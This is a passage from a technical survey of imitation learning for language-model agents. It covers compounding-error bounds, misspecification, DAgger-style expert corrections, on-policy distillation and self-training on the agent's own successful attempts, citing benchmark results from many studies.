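The number of steps does not appear in the bound because the proof counts whole trajectories on which the agent and the expert disagree. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 5% of tasks, the chance that 100 demonstrations all miss the disagreement is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, whether a task takes ten steps or a thousand. A longer demonstration has more steps at which a faulty policy can be detected, which offsets the greater number of steps at which it can fail. The agent and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of trajectories with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting, and covariate shift adds nothing to the bound.

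The older argument combines two worst cases that don't occur together. Per-step error can be as high as the theory allows when a few trajectories go wrong at nearly every step, but compounding is worst when the same number of errors are spread out so that each ruins a different trajectory.

Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari shooting game, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. They rescaled the rewards so that the total stayed the same as the runs got longer, and gave the imitator the same network design as the expert so it could represent the expert's policy. They found that the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

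### Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

Two of the conditions are easy to meet. An agent that receives 1 for success and 0 for failure has $R = 1$, and developers already use the log loss. If every step carried its own reward, $R$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would grow linearly with length, but not quadratically. When training stops short of the best solution, a loss that only counts wrong actions can make the bound depend on length again, but the log loss does not.

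The set of policies must also not become more complex as tasks get longer. A language model helps here because it applies the same weights at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for every step, and in that setting the loss can grow with $T^2$ even if the learner can ask the expert what to do as it acts. But shared weights aren't enough if the longer task is harder. When Foster and colleagues trained small language models to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the more complex policy that longer sequences require. A software agent that must remember a decision from 200 steps earlier faces the same difficulty.

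The bound is useful for showing how the quantities relate, but not for predicting how many demonstrations an agent needs. A 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Taken literally, the formula would require more than 600 billion demonstrations before it guaranteed anything. Real agents learn from thousands because pretraining has already made most of those settings irrelevant, which the formula doesn't account for.

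A language-model teacher usually samples its actions, so it may act differently each time it faces the same situation. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length when $R$ is fixed, but in the worst case it improves with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. Halving the possible shortfall then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The hardest condition to meet is that the student can represent the expert's policy. Researchers call a failure to meet it misspecification. A small model may lack the capacity to reproduce a large one, and the student may also lack information the expert had, such as the list of permitted actions given to ZeroHero's shopping expert.

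Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that misspecification can bring back the dependence on length, even with unlimited demonstrations. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the expert's distribution of trajectories and any that the student can produce, log-loss imitation may settle on a policy whose gap is of order $T\Delta$. (They measure the gap by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.)

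Training with log loss can select the worse of two policies because the loss adds up over steps. Suppose a student can either copy the expert perfectly on 99% of tasks and go badly wrong throughout the other 1%, or be slightly wrong at every step of every task. On long tasks, the loss from that 1% can be larger than the total loss from being slightly wrong everywhere, so training selects the second policy, although it fails far more often.

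Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method built from separate losses for each step can avoid this growth in general. This includes some methods that collect data on the learner's own path. A different estimator avoids the growth but is impractical to compute. The proof uses an example in which the misspecification is exponentially small, so it is unclear how often this limitation matters in practice.

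Some experimental evidence comes from *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), which trained simulated walking bodies to imitate experts that could see the exact state of the simulation, while the students saw only the last three observations. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, plain imitation fell further behind, even after the researchers rescaled the rewards. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect on similar tasks where the student could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, where the student cannot represent the expert, may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of demonstrations. This comparison spans two papers and uses simulated bodies rather than language models, but a small model copying a large one resembles Song and colleagues' setting more than the setting where the bound holds.

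Asking the expert about situations the student itself reaches can reduce what a small student has to represent. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give a method in which the student models only how much reward each action leads to under the expert's policy, not how the expert chooses. If the expert has a complicated habit for picking between two equally good tomatoes, the student can ignore it. They prove that fixed demonstrations can't provide the same reduction in general. In small control tasks, their method's advantage was largest when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's.

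*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes continuous movements, such as a robot's, where errors can grow exponentially, from choices among a fixed set, where errors compound comparatively mildly. Language-model agents are closer to the milder case because they write their actions as tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

### Two kitchens with identical demonstrations

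All of these bounds compare the agent with its expert. Even an agent that matched the expert perfectly would not have learned what happens after other actions, because demonstrations record only the results of the expert's actions.

Imagine two kitchens in which an expert heats a mug by closing the microwave door and pressing Start. The expert never does anything else, so recordings from the two kitchens are identical. The microwaves differ only in how they respond to other actions:

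| Action | Kitchen A | Kitchen B |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door and press Start | mug heats | mug heats |
| Press Start with the door open | display shows E1 | display shows E1 |
| After E1, close the door and press Start | mug heats | microwave breaks |
| After E1, press Cancel | microwave breaks | error clears |
| Press Quick Heat | door closes and mug heats | nothing happens |

An agent trained on these recordings might press Start too early. Let $q$ be the probability that it then closes the door and presses Start again, and suppose it otherwise presses Cancel. It recovers with probability $q$ in kitchen A and $1-q$ in kitchen B. Since the recordings from the two kitchens are identical, training gives the same $q$ in both, however many recordings there are. So in at least one kitchen, the agent breaks the microwave at least half the times it makes this mistake.

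This limit is separate from compounding error. An agent that copied the expert perfectly would never see E1, but it would also never discover that the Quick Heat button in kitchen A heats the mug faster.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, giving the learner a full description of how the environment responds lowers the worst-case loss by a factor of at least $\sqrt{T}$, up to constants, with no extra demonstrations. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the task, so $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 for a 100-step task. Foster and colleagues construct an example, which they acknowledge is somewhat contrived, where one situation that the expert never enters reveals which of two policies the expert is following. A learner that deliberately enters that situation can match the expert after a handful of attempts, while one that only studies demonstrations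 still does worse than the expert, by an amount that shrinks slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

A pretrained language model has probably been trained on microwave manuals, so it may start with a sensible $q$ if most microwaves behave like the one in kitchen A. Such general knowledge helps least with a company's internal software or an unusual website. Demonstrations by fallible experts also contain some mistakes and recoveries, but developers often filter the mistakes out.

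In the kitchens, one attempt after E1 is enough to tell the two microwaves apart. The attempt may break the microwave, which doesn't matter in a simulator that can be restarted but could be a serious problem on a live system.

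## Expert corrections on the agent's own path

If an expert never presses Start too early, their demonstrations won't show what to do about E1. Developers can fill this gap by letting the agent make the mistake and asking the expert what to do next. The agent's actions then determine which situations enter the training data, while the expert still supplies the action to copy in each one.

### How DAgger works

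Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and the learner imitates the recordings in the usual way.
2. The learner attempts the task itself, and a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action it would have taken there.
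4. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and retrain the learner on the whole pool. They then go back to step 2.

After the last round, they keep the version that does best on separate validation tasks.

Suppose the tomato agent opens the microwave. The pool gains the history up to that point, labelled with the expert's choice of next action, perhaps to try the refrigerator instead. The environment then carries out the agent's next action, not the expert's, so the agent may make more mistakes, and the expert labels the resulting situations too.

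The expert can also take some of the turns during step 2. In round $i$, the policy that acts is then

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\, \pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\, \hat{\pi}_i,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the current learner and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the expert takes a given turn. Developers usually start with $\beta_1 = 1$ and lower it towards 0. Early learners make many mistakes, and without some help they would fill the pool with situations that a better learner never reaches.

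In the racing game, where extra recordings had not helped the imitator, DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues also tried a platform game in which the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The imitator kept getting stuck against them, where it had no examples to follow. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but it learned how to get out from the expert's labels.

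The bound $uT\varepsilon$ from the previous section requires a low error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. DAgger provides this under certain conditions. After a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, at least one version of the learner loses no more than $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee good performance from limited data. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the DAgger-style experiments with language models described below stop after five rounds or fewer.

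### Why people rarely label every step

In DAgger, the expert chooses actions without seeing what they would do. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people choose badly under these conditions. A driver whose steering has no effect, or takes effect only some of the time, feels as if the car is responding late and starts to overcorrect. In their version, the person watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the car gets into danger, and hands it back afterwards. Only the stretches under the person's control enter the training data. On a road with parked cars to avoid, this learner improved faster and more steadily than DAgger's, whose results became erratic in later rounds as the person's share of control shrank. The method only works where a person can spot danger and react in time.

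Someone labelling a software agent's steps has time to think, but has many steps to label. One of the experiments below collects 512 attempts in each of five rounds. At 40 turns per attempt, that makes about 100,000 labels. At one minute per label, a programmer would need about 1,700 hours, and would have to wait for the model to retrain between rounds.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise for training an agent that operates computers. At each step, the newest version of the agent proposes several actions with its reasoning, and an annotator either accepts one or writes a better one. Accepting a good proposal should take less effort than writing one. But if the annotator corrects every mistake immediately, the agent never reaches the situations those mistakes would have led to, so the data may contain few examples of recovering from serious trouble. The method also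 still requires a person to review every step.

When a stronger model is the expert, no person has to label the agent's steps. The model can label them without breaks, and it isn't affected by the sense of delay that a human driver has.

### Letting the expert finish what the student started

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the student begin a software task and hand it to the expert at a turn drawn at random from 0 to 30. A program rewrites the history in the expert's format, and the expert continues without being told that another model wrote the first part. If the final code passes the project's tests, the attempt becomes training data, but the loss covers only the expert's turns. In one attempt, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

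The handover has a practical advantage over DAgger because the expert continues to the end and produces a result that tests can check. Tests can't evaluate a DAgger label, which is a single action that nobody executes.

Lauffer and colleagues compared these corrections with full demonstrations, using students already trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, corrections improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 31.2% of tasks before further training. Training it on 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations raised this to 39.0%, 4.6 percentage points higher than training it on 2,000 full demonstrations. Early experiments suggested that mixing the two worked better than using either alone.

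Another experiment tested whether late handovers are more useful than early ones. Training sets with handovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to success rates of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. This is the order expected from covariate shift, but the gap between first and last is only eight tasks out of 500.

### When the student's own successes do harm

The cheapest data in this experiment came from attempts that the student completed alone. Training on the successful ones did little for the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. Including the student's turns in the loss for corrected attempts had a similar effect. The larger student lost nearly all the benefit of the corrections, scoring 31.8% compared with 40.0% when the loss covered only the expert's turns. The smaller student scored the same either way.

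Some successful attempts contain loops, because an agent can read the same file over and over and still solve an easy task. Lauffer and colleagues removed attempts that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. These made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Loops can't fully explain why the larger student got worse when trained on its own successes, because this happened even after the filtering.

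### Measuring covariate shift in software agents

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from their expert. They ran two students and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 times each on ten software tasks. An embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, converted the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers. The researchers then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the student's histories and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance $d$ between them:

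$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term compares the averages $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$, and the second compares the spreads of the histories around them, $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. Different samples of the expert's own attempts stayed close together throughout.

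Both students diverged from the expert's path even though they had learned by imitating it. However, the measure can't distinguish harmful drift from harmless differences. A student that found the right file but described it in different words would also count as moving away from the expert.

### Mixing student and expert turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. Before each turn, a weighted coin toss determines whether the student or the teacher acts. Whichever one acts, the teacher labels the turn with the action the student should learn to copy. A second version resembles the handover described above, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

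The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems solved, measured on 466 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own text instead of writing corrections.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
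| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The GRPO row is weak evidence against reinforcement learning because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. The comparison with imitation is also uneven, since imitation used 684 successful attempts, while mixing collected 2,560 attempts and kept any that ended in a valid submission. The fairest comparison is with on-policy distillation, which used the same number of attempts and the same training settings as mixing. With the smaller student, mixing scored 3.9 points higher, or about 18 tasks.

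Much of the gain over the untrained model comes from learning to submit a solution at all. The untrained 4B model did so in only 52% of tasks, compared with about 98% after either imitation or mixing. Since both methods lead to similar submission rates, mixing outperforms imitation by producing better solutions.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how much the student's choice of words diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Under imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Covariate shift would explain the later rise under imitation, but so could overfitting to the 684 recordings.

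The teacher chose most of the turns in every round of training data: all of them in the first, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. Even in the last rounds, the student had only a 6.4% chance of choosing three given turns in a row ($0.4^3$), so it seldom had to deal with a long series of its own mistakes. The good results may come as much from the teacher keeping attempts on course as from the student's exploration.

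### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole attempt, and the teacher only calculates how probable it would have found each token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

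Suppose the student gives opening the microwave a probability of 0.6 and opening the refrigerator 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.95) \approx 1.1$, mainly because the student gives the microwave a much higher probability than the teacher does. If both models gave the same probabilities, the divergence would be zero.

DAgger needs only the teacher's text, which any commercial model provides. Distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and the companies behind closed models such as GPT and Gemini generally don't release these. Distillation also usually scores only the actions the student writes. If the student never writes an action involving the refrigerator, the teacher can give the microwave a low score but can't suggest the refrigerator instead.

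The teacher's judgment may also get worse as the student makes more mistakes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as an attempt went on. They conclude that the student was leading the teacher into unfamiliar situations, where its advice is least reliable. This evidence is indirect, because a reliable teacher would also assign low probability to bad actions. *State-OPD* (2026) provides more specific evidence. The measured gap between student and teacher shrank during an attempt, but this trend reversed when the researchers hid the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher, so some of the teacher's apparent agreement came from having that reasoning in its input.

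Li, Zheng and colleagues respond by letting the teacher take a share of the turns, as DAgger does, and reducing that share from 100% to zero over the first four fifths of training. Averaged over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate from 16.1% to 19.9%. Keeping the teacher's share constant didn't help, probably because the student got too little practice at recovering alone. Success was 16.1% when the teacher took a quarter of the turns and 14.8% when it took three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with the good results of the software experiment, where the teacher kept 60% of the turns, but the tasks and the losses differed.

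*Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that good advice can also be wrong for a particular student, because the teacher's action may lead to a situation that the teacher could handle but the student can't. Its method tries the teacher's action, lets the student continue from there, and gives the advice more weight if the student then does better on the task. This helps correct for the teacher's greater skill, but it requires extra attempts and a reliable way to score them.

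### Comparing actions without running the environment

All of these methods have to run the environment, which can be slow or expensive. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid this by going back to recorded expert trajectories. At each recorded step, the student proposes four actions. The program discards any that are invalid or match the expert's, and keeps the one the student considers most probable. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action $a^+$ relative to the student's action $a^-$:

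$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid c)}\right]\right).$$

In this formula, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student after ordinary imitation, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the student favours the expert's action over its own. Chen and Yuille add the usual imitation loss to keep the expert's action from becoming less probable.

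On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of tasks after imitation and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. GRPO reached 40.0%, a difference from Agentic-DPO that is within the margin of error. However, each GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an imitation step, while each Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

Some of the improvement comes from a separate technique that rewrites each recorded step in several formats, for example with renamed tools. This technique accounted for only about two points on τ-bench but most of the gain on StableToolBench, a test of choosing and calling tools. There, a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 57.1% to 83.4% with the rewritten data alone, and to 90.9% when the comparisons were added.

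Unlike plain imitation, Agentic-DPO teaches the student which of its own likely choices to avoid, but only in situations the expert reached. If the student proposes pressing Start with the door open, training discourages that choice, but E1 never appears because the action isn't carried out. The method may therefore make the first mistake rarer, but it can't teach the agent to recover from one. It also treats every action that differs from the expert's as wrong, including taking an equally good second tomato. Chen and Yuille recommend it where the recordings already cover the important decisions.

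### An expert that knows more

Correcting a student can be harder than doing the task. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, give the example of a student that has put the wrong object in the microwave. The expert must first notice this and take the object out, which it would never have to do in its own attempts. To make correction easier, Choudhury and Sodhi give the expert information that the student doesn't have. In ALFWorld, the expert sees where the objects are and which actions would solve the task, and in WebShop it sees which product is correct.

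With GPT-4o as this informed expert, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 65.7% of unseen ALFWorld tasks after imitation and 91.0% after one round of corrections. Its success rate fell to 83.6% in the second round and rose to 91.8% in the third. Without the extra information, GPT-4o itself solved only 65.7%, far less than the model trained on its corrections.

The expert has to limit how much its corrections rely on hidden information. If it sends the student straight to the right shelf, the student can't learn why to go there, because nothing in its own history indicates that shelf. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore instruct the expert to suggest actions that make sense without the hidden information, such as checking the places where mugs are usually kept. When the corrections relied too heavily on hidden information, success dropped to about 5%.

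The expert doesn't have to be a stronger model. When the Llama model corrected itself using the hidden information, it improved from 65.7% to 82.1% in one round and later reached 91.8%. Someone still has to supply that information, which is easy in a simulator that stores the position of every object but often impossible on a live website.

These methods can therefore remove the need for humans to label each step, but they still need an expert that acts better than the student in the situations the student reaches. A larger model can usually be the expert for a small one. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use, and must rely on human specialists or on information hidden from the student.

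## Fine-tuning an agent on its own successful attempts

Whenever an agent completes a task, it produces a demonstration of that task. If a verifier (a program or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded) can pick out the successful attempts, the agent can learn to imitate them as it would an expert's demonstrations. Nobody has to supply the right actions, so developers can use this method even when they have no stronger model to copy.

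### The training loop

1. The developers train the agent on a modest set of expert demonstrations, so that it learns the format and can complete some tasks.
2. The agent attempts a larger set of tasks, including many that have no demonstration.
3. The verifier scores each attempt, and the developers discard the failures.
4. They fine-tune the agent on the successes, usually mixed with the original demonstrations, and go back to step 2.

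If the tomato agent succeeds in three kitchens out of ten, only those three attempts, including the agent's own reasoning and commands, go into the training data.

Researchers use the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning whether the successful attempts come from the agent itself or from a teacher. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, used the model Kimi K3 as a teacher and kept 40,820 successes from about 159,000 attempts as demonstrations. This section covers agents that learn from their own attempts.

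Filtering the trajectories is essential. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before self-training. Self-training on 1,181 unfiltered trajectories cut this to 0.205, while the same number of filtered ones raised it to 0.421. In that experiment, filtering mainly prevented a large drop and produced only a small gain over the original model.

### Why imitating successes raises the reward

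The main example of this approach is AgentEvol, the training method Xi and colleagues introduced in the AgentGym paper. They wanted to maximise the expected reward $\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta)$, but considered standard reinforcement learning too computationally demanding and unstable for long tasks in many environments, so AgentEvol alternates between two simpler steps.

Let $\pi_m$ be the agent's policy at the start of round $m$. The first step estimates how the agent's successful attempts are distributed:

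$$q_m(\tau) = \frac{\pi_m(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{\mathcal{J}(\pi_m)}.$$

This is the earlier formula for filtered expert demonstrations, with the agent in the expert's place. The second step looks for a new policy $\pi_\theta$ as close as possible to $q_m$, by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_\tau q_m(\tau) \log q_m(\tau) - \sum_\tau q_m(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

Only the last sum depends on $\theta$. Substituting the formula for $q_m$ and dropping the constant $\mathcal{J}(\pi_m)$ leaves the objective to maximise:

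$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_m}\big[r(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

If the reward is 0 or 1, failed attempts contribute nothing to the objective. Each success contributes $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid c_t)$, which is the imitation loss with its sign reversed, so maximising the objective means imitating the agent's own successes. Xi and colleagues used only these two rewards, so a WebShop purchase that met three of four conditions counted as a failure.

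*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof that connects this objective to the expected reward. It rewrites the new policy's reward as an average over the old policy's attempts, then uses the fact that $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$:

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_m}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_m(\tau)}\, r(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_m}\!\left[r(\tau)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_m(\tau)}\right)\right].$$

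The right-hand side is AgentEvol's objective plus a constant. It equals the old policy's expected reward when the new and old policies are the same, so any change from the old policy that raises the right-hand side must also raise the expected reward. This guarantee holds for exact averages over the training tasks, but a real training run uses only a sample of attempts, and the proof doesn't cover new tasks.

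Dropping the failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective containing only successes has an upper limit, because a log probability can't exceed zero. If failures counted negatively, training could keep improving the objective by pushing their probabilities towards zero, which can wreck the model. But the failures may contain useful information. *Agent Q* (2024) found that methods that train only on successes tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes combine the two approaches. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) filters a model's outputs from one stage of reinforcement learning and uses them to train a fresh copy for the next stage.

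### Where AgentEvol won and lost

Xi and colleagues built 14 environments and tested AgentEvol on 11 of them, using Llama-2 7B. They first trained the model on 6,130 demonstrations from several environments. In each of four rounds, the agent attempted every training task once, and fine-tuning then restarted from the initial agent to limit overfitting. The four rounds took about 20 hours on eight GPUs.

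For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama-2 7B on 14,485 demonstrations. These included demonstrations of the tasks that AgentEvol practised without any, wherever the experts had produced a usable one. The scores below are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI and ScienceWorld, where they are average rewards out of 100.

| Environment | Test tasks | 6,130 demonstrations | AgentEvol | 14,485 demonstrations |
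|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 66.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| BabyAI, moving objects on a grid | 90 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| TextCraft, crafting items | 100 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Film database | 20 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| To-do list | 20 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 200 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Maze | 25 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Weather data | 20 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
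| Wordle | 25 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 200 | 26.4 | 38.0 | 74.5 |

AgentEvol used fewer than half as many demonstrations as the comparison model and beat it in seven environments, tied in one and lost in three. Its leads in the to-do list and BIRD environments are only one task each, and its lead in WebShop is six tasks out of 200. Its leads in ALFWorld and BabyAI are larger.

The largest loss was in ScienceWorld, where the expert was a script that knew the solutions. The script provided a demonstration for all 2,120 training tasks, including many that the agent couldn't solve. AgentEvol's starting score of 26.4 included partial credit, but only complete solutions entered its training data, so it probably had few successes to learn from. In Wordle, the agent solved three of 25 puzzles both before and after practice.

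In WebShop, the larger collection has only 3,930 demonstrations for about 6,700 training tasks, so AgentEvol could add successes on tasks that had no demonstration. This doesn't explain every win, since AgentEvol also came out ahead in BabyAI, where every training task had a demonstration. The agent's starting ability matters too. A 13-billion-parameter model beat its comparison model in all four environments tested. A 1.3-billion-parameter model won in three but lost in ALFWorld, where practice raised its score from 33.0% to 54.5%, while the model trained on the larger set of demonstrations reached 62.5%.

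### New tasks help more than repeated attempts

Xi and colleagues then tested what kind of practice mattered. In one version, the agent practised only the tasks it already had demonstrations for. In another, it practised the full set of tasks, with three attempts at each per round instead of one.

| Practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 77.5 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
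| Original tasks only | 70.0 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 49.0 |
| Full set, one attempt | 77.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| Full set, three attempts | 78.5 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 68.0 |

When the agent practiced only on the original tasks, it lost between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain. Tripling the attempts added at most three points. AgentEvol therefore needs fewer demonstrations but many additional tasks, each with a way to check the result. Xi and colleagues assembled 20,509 task instructions, taking some from existing collections and having GPT models write the others.

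### Tasks the agent never solves

A task that the agent never solves adds nothing to its training data. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes $K$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
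| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AgentEvol made a total of four attempts at each task over its four rounds. If the agent's ability stayed constant, a task with a 1% success rate would have had only a 4% chance of producing a success to train on. A task with a 0.1% success rate would need 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. In practice, a task's success rate can rise between rounds, because what the agent learns from other tasks may help.

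Easy tasks are also overrepresented among the successful attempts. Suppose an agent tries 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones ten times each, succeeding on 90% of the easy attempts and 5% of the hard ones. On average, the training data will contain 900 easy successes and 50 hard ones, so only about 5% of the examples will come from hard tasks.

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw this problem in WebShop, in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*. GPT-4, their expert, solved only about 35% of the training tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on its successes, then let the model practise. About half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed stayed unsolved. On many of these, the model bought an unsuitable product from the first page of results instead of looking at the next page. After three rounds of training, the model solved 52.0% of test tasks when it had practised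 with one attempt per task per round, and 53.6% with six.

GPT-4 often did turn the page on these tasks, but failed for some other reason. Lan and colleagues therefore restarted the agent from five points along each failed GPT-4 attempt. If the agent succeeded from one of these points, they trained it on GPT-4's actions up to that point and its own actions afterwards. They kept at most one solution per task so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate the training data. With the same number of practice attempts as before, the success rate rose from 53.6% to 58.4%. Adding failed attempts by the cheaper GPT-3.5 raised it to 62.0%.

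Starting closer to the goal raises $p$, which for a hard task can help far more than raising $K$. However, this method needs an expert that gets partway through the task and an environment that can return to an intermediate state, which is easy in a simulated shop but usually impossible on a live website.

### What happens after several rounds

AgentEvol's gains flattened by the fourth round. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model grader selected a dialogue agent's best attempts for fine-tuning. After one round, the number of top-rated attempts rose by 55% in conversations about fashion and 43% in those about furniture. Later rounds brought smaller gains, and the sixth made the agent worse.

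One possible reason is that the agent's attempts become less varied. According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated training can raise success on single attempts while making a model's outputs more alike and biasing it towards easier problems. An agent that always tries the same approach may do well on familiar tasks but have little chance of solving one that needs a different approach.

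Successful attempts can also teach bad habits, as they did for the software students in the previous section. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, report that an agent trained on successes with many redundant steps may click the same place endlessly. They use another model to find these steps and exclude them from the loss.

To reach harder tasks, EvoCUA also stops early on tasks the agent solves easily and spends more attempts on those it solves only sometimes. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B, the largest OpenCUA model, only on its own successes. The first round used 20,000 training samples and improved its OSWorld success rate by 2.6 percentage points. A second round with 226,000 samples brought the total gain to 6.8 points, and a million samples pooled from three rounds brought it to 8.1. The last increase in data was roughly fourfold but added only 1.3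 points.

### Learning from failed attempts

Discarding failures wastes much of the agent's practice, especially on hard tasks. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO, a method that uses them. The agent first learns from demonstrations, then attempts each training task itself. When its attempt receives a lower reward than the expert's trajectory for the same task, ETO pairs the two.

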